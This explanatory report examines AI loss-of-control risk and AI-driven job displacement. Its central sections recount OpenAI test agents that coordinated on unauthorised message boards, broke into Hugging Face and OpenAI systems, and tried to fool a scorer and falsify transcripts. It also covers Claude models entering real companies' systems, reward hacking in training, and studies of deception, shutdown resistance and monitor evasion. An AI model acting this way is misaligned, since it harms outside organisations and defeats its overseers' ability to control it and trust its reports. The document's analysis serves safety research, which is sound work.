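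Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, but he gave no probability. According to the Korea Times, there is no widely accepted estimate of when any such catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely it is. Bengio's report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Given this uncertainty, the gap between Christiano's estimates for the fastest path and for a more careful one is probably more useful than either number, because it shows that he thinks a large part of the risk depends on how quickly and carelessly companies choose to build.

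## What the incidents and experiments so far show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The attack is the most useful real case for judging the argument about autonomy, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

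### The test and the attack

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents had to work alone, on isolated computers without internet access. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

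Many of the tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves. The agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

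OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators at the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

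On 11 July the agents found a way into Hugging Face, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The warnings that people saw

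People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier, during the training and testing of the same research model.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert that led responders to an ExploitGym run with an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
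| 4 and 5 July | An outage caused by the agents, and signs that they had taken over a shared service | Rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face, meanwhile, had discovered the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. Three days later OpenAI realised that the intruders were probably its own agents.

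Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a failure to act on several signs. That seems fair, because OpenAI noticed the problem early but misjudged how serious it was. Its responders knew on 27 June that agents were using an unauthorised message board, yet agents were still running the same kind of test 22 days later.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack.

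### How it ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Some of those agents noticed that they had lost access. One thought the service was overloaded and wrote that it would wait. But agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a group of its computers. Agents running on a different unreleased model contributed by picking up material that earlier agents had left behind.

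OpenAI's responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled the places where agents had left messages. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work that used the research model and closely related models, though they found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. People regained control within days of understanding the problem, so this was not loss of control in the strict sense. The earlier repair is less reassuring, because OpenAI erased the message board on 6 July and agents had built another by 8 July.

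### What the agents were after

The first public explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The scorer was the main interest of about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions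 or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents expected a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a person, but none did.

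These events support part of the argument about instrumental goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful later. They showed less sign of self-preservation. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. They may have given up little, since many of them had already concluded that they would fail their own tasks.

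The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests. In the reasoning the researchers read, the agents discussed fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the company means different records.

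OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The figures on motive come from this kind of analysis, and nobody had time to check them closely.

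### Training and set-up

OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour before the attack. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained and copied the original anyway and received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings increasingly often during one of the research model's training runs.

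Training had also encouraged the unauthorised messages. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an approved tool, and it thinks the agents generalised from this to cooperating without permission. The first known note dates from 12 May, when an agent asked other agents for a file it needed for its task. The file was unavailable, which had unintentionally made the task impossible.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that the cause lay in training. OpenAI showed that the behaviour became more common as training went on, but it has not reported training the same model without the faulty rewards to see whether the attack would still have happened. The independent investigation did not cover this question.

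The test was also badly designed, combining impossible tasks with very long working times, a service the agents shared, and no monitoring of their reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, it found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The same model can therefore be much safer or more dangerous depending on its setup. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier for this reason, but impossible tasks are common in ordinary work, and employers often don't notice that they are impossible.

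### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In each incident, the model was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been told that the setting was simulated and had no internet access. This was untrue because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

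Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently, a review of 10,000 would have had only about a 35% chance of finding any. The rate is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it can reach a real target, because in most of the runs it may not have been able to reach one.

Two of the three affected organisations had not detected the intrusion, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products.

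A model that attacks a real company because its instructions say the company is imaginary has made a factual mistake. That does not explain what OpenAI's agents did, since their reasoning shows they knew Hugging Face was real. The set-up does not fully explain Anthropic's cases either. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. If they differed in the same situation, their training probably contributed to the difference.

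The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, in an account covering 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from companies other than OpenAI have set up improvised message boards too, so this behaviour is probably not limited to one research model.

| Case | Did anyone specify it? | Training or faulty set-up? | Could people stop it? |
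|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards at OpenAI, May to early July | No | Both | Only briefly, as agents rebuilt the board within two days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Attacks on assigned programs, but not on Hugging Face | Both | Yes, though Hugging Face did it without knowing whose agents they were |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | No | Both | Yes, once OpenAI acted on an alert |
| Anthropic's three cases | Attacks, but on imaginary targets | Mostly set-up | Yes, but Anthropic learned of them only by searching old records |

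In every case in the table, people could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. Reaching that understanding took days to weeks, and in Anthropic's cases it depended on news of a problem at another company.

### Counting incidents

METR had documented 44 cases by the summer of 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Loss of Control Observatory reports much larger numbers, including over 300 incidents in July 2026 alone. It gathers them from what people post on X, the social network, so its count depends on three things:

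reported incidents = actual incidents × share that people post × share that the search finds

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in each of two months and the search finds every post about them. If users post about 10% of incidents in the first month, the count is 100. If news of an attack makes people more alert and they post about 30% in the second, the count is 300, although the systems have not changed. There was news of this kind in July 2026. Growing use of agents would also raise the number of incidents, even if no single agent behaved worse.

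The Observatory's figures can also be too low, because people don't post about incidents they haven't noticed. Two of the companies that Claude entered had noticed nothing. The figures are useful for finding examples to investigate, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave without estimates of how many tasks agents carried out and how many failures went unreported.

### What experiments add

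Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many times they ran each test. Uuk and colleagues, in their review of October 2026, judged the experimental evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, and three of them separately rated each study on three kinds of validity. Tests of whether a model resists being switched off illustrate all three:

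- Construct validity asks whether the test measures what it claims to. A model that avoids shutdown might be protecting itself, or it might simply put finishing the task above an instruction to stop.
- Content validity asks whether the test covers the whole property. A model may accept one way of being stopped and resist another.
- External validity asks whether the result would hold in real use, outside an artificial scenario.

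A study that was insufficient on any of the three criteria counted as speculative, however well it did on the others. Studies that mostly called for caution could support only a verdict of "weakly" plausible or implausible.

| Property | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | The broadest evidence, from seven assessments |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
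| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow settings, or both |
| Autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help) | Speculative | Two studies that point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found against it |

No study scored highly on external validity. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so the evidence from a more representative selection might have been even weaker. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the review's conclusion about situational awareness already looks out of date, since newer models often recognise that they are being tested. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, so it provides no evidence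 on whether that is happening.

The July attack had some of the realism that the 19 studies lacked, because nobody staged it to provoke misbehaviour and the victim was a real company. But it still took place inside a hacking test. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never get strong external validity for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible person would let the danger occur just to measure it.

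Researchers can instead use contained simulations to try to predict failures. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A model scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 would get a combined score of 0.24. If better monitoring cut the third score to 0.1, the combined score would fall to 0.048, even though the model's motives and capabilities were unchanged.

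The researchers then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model achieved a harmful aim without the monitor catching it. The scores and failure rates correlated at 0.84 across the models. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because they based the simulations on the same behaviours that the scores measure. The monitor was a fairly old model, GPT-4.1, and a stronger one might have caught more. The difference between two similarly capable models is more informative. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which counts against the idea that a system becomes uncontrollable simply by becoming more capable.

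Laboratory studies have also found models that interfere with the mechanisms people use to stop or supervise them. Researchers arranged the conditions to bring out this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen elsewhere. They also don't show whether a model that resists in a short exercise would keep resisting people determined to switch it off.

### Two readings of the same events

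Stuart Russell has long argued that the basic mistake is to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because such a machine has a reason to get round whatever stands in its way, including its owner. He would rather have machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. His argument offers one way to read the incidents, and it fits the July attack well. Each agent had a score to obtain, and many kept pursuing it after writing that their users had not authorised the means. A more deferential agent would have reported that its task was impossible.

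The rival view is that these were containment failures. The companies asked their models to hack, removed the usual safeguards and ran the models in environments that leaked, so the remedy is better isolation, monitoring and response, which are ordinary security work. One of the investigators wrote a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that was republished on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there offers a similarly plain explanation, suggesting that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. The investigator took a much graver view, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

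The containment view fits Anthropic's cases best, because the models had false information about where they were. It explains less about OpenAI's cases. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why so many attacked it when they knew they shouldn't. The 100-fold improvement under normal product settings suggests that practical safeguards can hold back a bad tendency without removing it. But isolation can't protect outsiders from agents that need to reach them, and companies sell agents to work on the open internet and in customers' systems. There, the remaining protection comes from limited permissions, monitoring and the agent's own willingness to stop.

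## What is known about jobs lost to AI

Even an AI system that follows its instructions perfectly can put someone out of work. Economists study this by dividing jobs into tasks, such as checking an invoice or answering a complaint. An occupation's exposure to AI is the extent to which AI could do its tasks or speed them up, whether or not any employer uses it that way.

AI can displace jobs by leading firms to lay people off or stop filling vacancies. Unfilled vacancies are harder to notice because nobody loses a job they already had. Technology also creates new tasks, such as building the data centres that run AI.

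### Why faster work can mean fewer jobs or more

Suppose that an agency employs 100 translators, who each translate 10 pages a day, and that new software doubles their output.

translators needed = pages sold ÷ pages per translator

| | Pages sold per day | Pages per translator | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Demand grows by 50% | 1,500 | 20 | 75 |
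| Demand grows by 150% | 2,500 | 20 | 125 |

The agency needs more translators only if its sales more than double. That depends on whether it passes the savings on to customers and how strongly they respond to a lower price. Translation could be equally exposed to AI whether or not sales grow that much, so an exposure score alone cannot predict whether employment will rise or fall.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

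The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first published in August 2025. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using data from the US payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

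Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Only part of this 19% is a fall in the number of jobs. The rest is job growth that young people in exposed occupations missed. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

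Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in their sample rose by about 6%. Firms had hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's records of Claude use show people having AI do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising. One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, and beginners have little experience.

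The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their own checks give reasons for caution:

- Taking account of how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work they trained for.
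- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and too many exposed jobs to represent the whole country.
- Young people in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic. The gap has since moved against them by about 30 points, of which about 13 only reversed that boom.

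The remaining 17 points are harder to dismiss, because a reversal of the boom should have stopped once employment returned to its earlier pattern.

### Remote work and other explanations

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. US rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap hardly changed. Their sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

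Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They argue that firms prefer experienced staff because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when people work from home.

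Office jobs rank high in exposure to both AI and remote work, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The two measures of exposure put occupations in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler examined each measure alone, a large difference in exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they examined the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

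Some occupations help to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but can't work from home, while family therapists can work remotely and are much less exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even where remote work was impractical. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to their payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements and defined junior workers largely by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and defined them by age.

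The timing supports Lambert and Schindler's explanation, at least for the start of the decline. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that on the day ChatGPT came out, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points lower than in 2019, so ChatGPT can't have caused that early fall. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, which is hard to explain by a change that happened in 2020 unless firms were slow to react to it.

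Evidence also suggests that AI has contributed less to unemployment among new graduates than many of them suspect. Unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 27 was a little over 5% in mid-2026, and the gap between them and older graduates seemed to be widening, according to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a New York Federal Reserve analysis that linked the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain it.

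The evidence on pay is similar. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, particularly the recent part, but nobody has convincingly measured how much.

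### Firms that use AI and whole economies

Studies of exposure infer the effects of AI from the kind of work people do, without knowing which employers have adopted it. Denmark has better data, because an official survey asks firms whether they use AI and a register records every wage payment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it. Because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more educated workers, the study measures each firm's employment against its own trend from 2021 and 2022.

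Employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen about 6% below its earlier trend after two years, relative to other firms, and about 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and wages did not change. In occupations exposed to AI, employment at the firms using it was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

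This is some of the strongest evidence of displacement, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because an owner who has decided to keep a firm small might both buy AI and stop hiring. The effect was also too small to show in Danish employment as a whole. Exposed industries lost jobs, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to the adoption of AI.

Lambert and Schindler describe an earlier Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The two results can both be right, because a worker who keeps her job doesn't lose pay when her employer leaves the next vacancy unfilled, and because the gap between firms nearly doubled after those two years.

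In the United States, an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the UN's International Labour Organization that covers studies of online platforms as well as ordinary employers, concludes that large-scale displacement remains limited. Freelancers could lose work earlier than employees, because a client who buys one task at a time can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. These losses might barely show up in payroll data.

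Survey results on AI job losses vary with which managers are asked and what they are asked. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 90% of firms reported no change in staff numbers due to AI over three years (AI News, 2026). But *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes a survey of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers across Europe, in which 28% reported job cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025. The second survey came from an employment law firm, whose contacts may be unusually likely to deal with redundancies. It also counted cuts that employers made because they anticipated using AI, so some of those jobs may have gone before any software could do the work.

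### Announcements, estimates and forecasts

Many of the figures in the news do not measure displacement directly.

| Figure for the United States | Kind of figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 layoffs, May 2023 to October 2026 | Announcements in which companies cited AI | Goldman Sachs, an investment bank |
| 142,393 job cuts, January to November 2026 | Announcements in which employers cited AI | Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs |
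| About 11,000 fewer jobs a month, June 2026 | Estimate from a model of the affected industries | Goldman Sachs |
| One in 11 workers displaced | Forecast | Goldman Sachs |

Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) warns against adding the two counts of announcements, because many layoffs may appear in both. Announcements also leave out hiring freezes, which the payroll studies suggest are the main way firms adjust. They can also exaggerate the effect, because an announced cut may not happen and because investors may react better when a company blames new technology than when it blames poor sales.

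The monthly figures also give reason for doubt. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Challenger recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness didn't change that sharply over those months, so the counts partly reflect when large companies make announcements and which reasons they choose to give.

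### How much there is to explain at the end of 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million workers who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. Goldman's figure of 208,000 layoffs is less than 3% of that number, even though it covers a slightly longer period. The national unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, and employment outside farming fell by 6,000 that month. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment, which fits both the Stanford and the Danish results.

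The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in December 2026. Of the employers that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Of those that don't use it, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts said that AI had played a major role, and another 24% said it had played a minor one. The share of all AI-using employers that cut staff mainly or partly because of AI is therefore small:

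- AI played a major role: 11% × 9% ≈ 1%
- AI played any role: 11% × 33% ≈ 3.6%

Managers may not know what caused a job cut, and may not count jobs they never advertised. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* concludes that there is no widespread displacement today, but that AI seems to threaten beginners and low-skilled workers more than others.

Some occupations have lost far more jobs than the averages show. Goldman found that employment in US call centres was 39% below its trend, though that comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Losing a job can also do lasting damage. Goldman studied over 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Since 2025, people laid off from jobs exposed to AI have taken about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find new work, and they were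 about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

The workers in Goldman's study had not been asked whether they lost their jobs because of AI. Goldman scored each lost job on its exposure to AI, how widely its industry had adopted AI and whether the employer had abolished the post, then treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Because Goldman chose that share, the study can suggest how such workers fare, but not how many there are. Workers aged 35 or over were delayed by about five weeks in finding new work, compared with three weeks for younger workers. Older workers seem less likely to be kept out of jobs by AI, but they recover more slowly if they lose their jobs.

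The displacement measured by the end of 2026 is real but limited. It consists mainly of jobs that young people did not get, though the share due to AI is uncertain, and of losses in a few occupations and smaller firms. No study has found a fall in a country's total employment that AI clearly caused.

### Why economists disagree about what comes next

Current figures can't settle the argument about future job losses, because economists disagree about how cheap AI labour will become. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people's general abilities kept them employed and real wages rose. AI might break this pattern if it can do nearly every task more cheaply than people, but being better at those tasks would not be enough.

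Suppose a machine can either draft a contract worth £100 or process ten insurance claims in an hour, while a person can process eight claims. If machine hours are scarce, using one for claims means giving up a £100 contract, so each claim costs £10 and the person could earn up to £80 an hour despite being slower. If machine hours become so plentiful that they cost £1 each, a claim costs 10p. The person might still find work, but no employer would pay more than 80p an hour for processing claims, which is too little to live on.

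The history of earlier machines offers little reassurance if AI will outperform people at everything within a few years, as Christiano thinks possible. Wages are more likely to hold up if computing power remains scarce or people still prefer human nurses and teachers.

The speed of adoption is also in dispute. The OECD surveyed nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries and found that fewer than 10% use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). The figure was about 18% in a European Central Bank survey that counted only people with jobs. Adoption can be fast once it starts. For example, the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% to 43% in two years. But the OECD found that many firms still use off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, which is a smaller change than reorganising a company around AI.

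Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that 71% of the AI-using employers in the OECD survey expected AI to have no effect on their staff numbers over the next year, while 19% expected an increase and 9% a reduction. These expectations may not hold in a recession. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs argues companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. If he is right, a stable labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen when sales fall.

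New work could make up for some of the losses. Goldman estimates that US construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the usual trend since 2022. That is larger than its count of layoffs attributed to AI, but the difference between the two isn't a net gain in jobs, because the figures cover different periods and the layoff count leaves out people whom firms never hired. Construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and a dismissed graphic designer can't quickly become an electrician. In the longer run, a new task creates a job only if employers would rather pay a person than a machine to do it, so new jobs depend on people keeping some advantage in cost, skill or trust.

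## Whether job displacement is an early instance of losing control

Most people's influence over firms and governments depends partly on their work. Employers need staff, governments tax wages, and a strike can stop a railway. If AI did the work instead, people might lose some of this influence along with their pay. Job displacement could be connected to losing control over AI in three ways:

- Losing jobs to AI is itself a loss of control.
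- Losing jobs to AI causes a loss of control later.
- Displacement and loss of control are separate problems, but competition to hand work to machines drives both.

Egan reports that Hinton discussed job displacement and loss of control together in August 2026 but counted them as separate dangers. The only link he drew between them was the companies' motive for denying both, and he does not claim that one is a form of the other.

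### When losing a job is a loss of control

Chin and colleagues define loss of control in terms of people's ability to reach their own goals. By that definition, a translator who loses her work to software and can't pay her rent has lost control, but the agency that replaced her has not, because it wanted cheaper translations and got them. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes incapacitation, where AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want, from domination, where the systems exercise power over people. Mass unemployment could incapacitate millions of people without any AI system dominating anyone.

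History also counts against treating displacement as a loss of control in itself. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), describes Engel's Pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when real wages stagnated while output per worker rose rapidly. Power looms put hand-weavers out of work, and living standards fell. This was a disaster for many families, but the owners could still stop the looms at any time.

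Some job losses do reduce human control, because the work itself is a form of control. Inspectors, auditors and code reviewers look for mistakes and can stop them from spreading. If software replaces an inspector, the organisation loses a human check as well as an employee. The number of jobs lost is therefore a poor measure of lost control unless one also knows what the jobs were.

### How losing jobs could lead to losing influence

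*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a short chain from displacement to loss of control: AI systems gain general capabilities, they displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy because they can't afford to live. The fuller argument is called gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their labour and decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

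1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
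5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The most important claim is that these social systems depend on people's work. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she has money because other people need her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that about 60% of US output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn the wages that give firms a reason to supply what they want.

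States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that treats them too badly may fall. Cultures have depended on people too, so an ideology that ruined all its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology.

The loss of control would be passive, because each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Unlike the risk of an active takeover, which depends on the goals of AI systems, gradual disempowerment depends on the incentives of firms and governments.

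### Growing richer and losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic decisions shrinks, but they remain comfortable or even become richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms by the usual measures. The invented figures below illustrate the difference, with "necessities" covering food, housing and energy.

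| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending in the economy | £100 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Spending that people direct | £90 | £180 | £180 |
| People's share | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| Cost of necessities | £30 | £45 | £240 |
| Left after necessities | £60 | £135 | −£60 |

In both scenarios, people direct twice as much spending as before and make the same small share of decisions, but prices differ. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities unaffordable even if entertainment became almost free.

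Growth and wages could both be misleading in the meantime. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. Rising wages are therefore compatible with their argument, which makes it hard to test early. The modest displacement measured by the end of 2026 is weak evidence for or against it.

### The comparison with oil states

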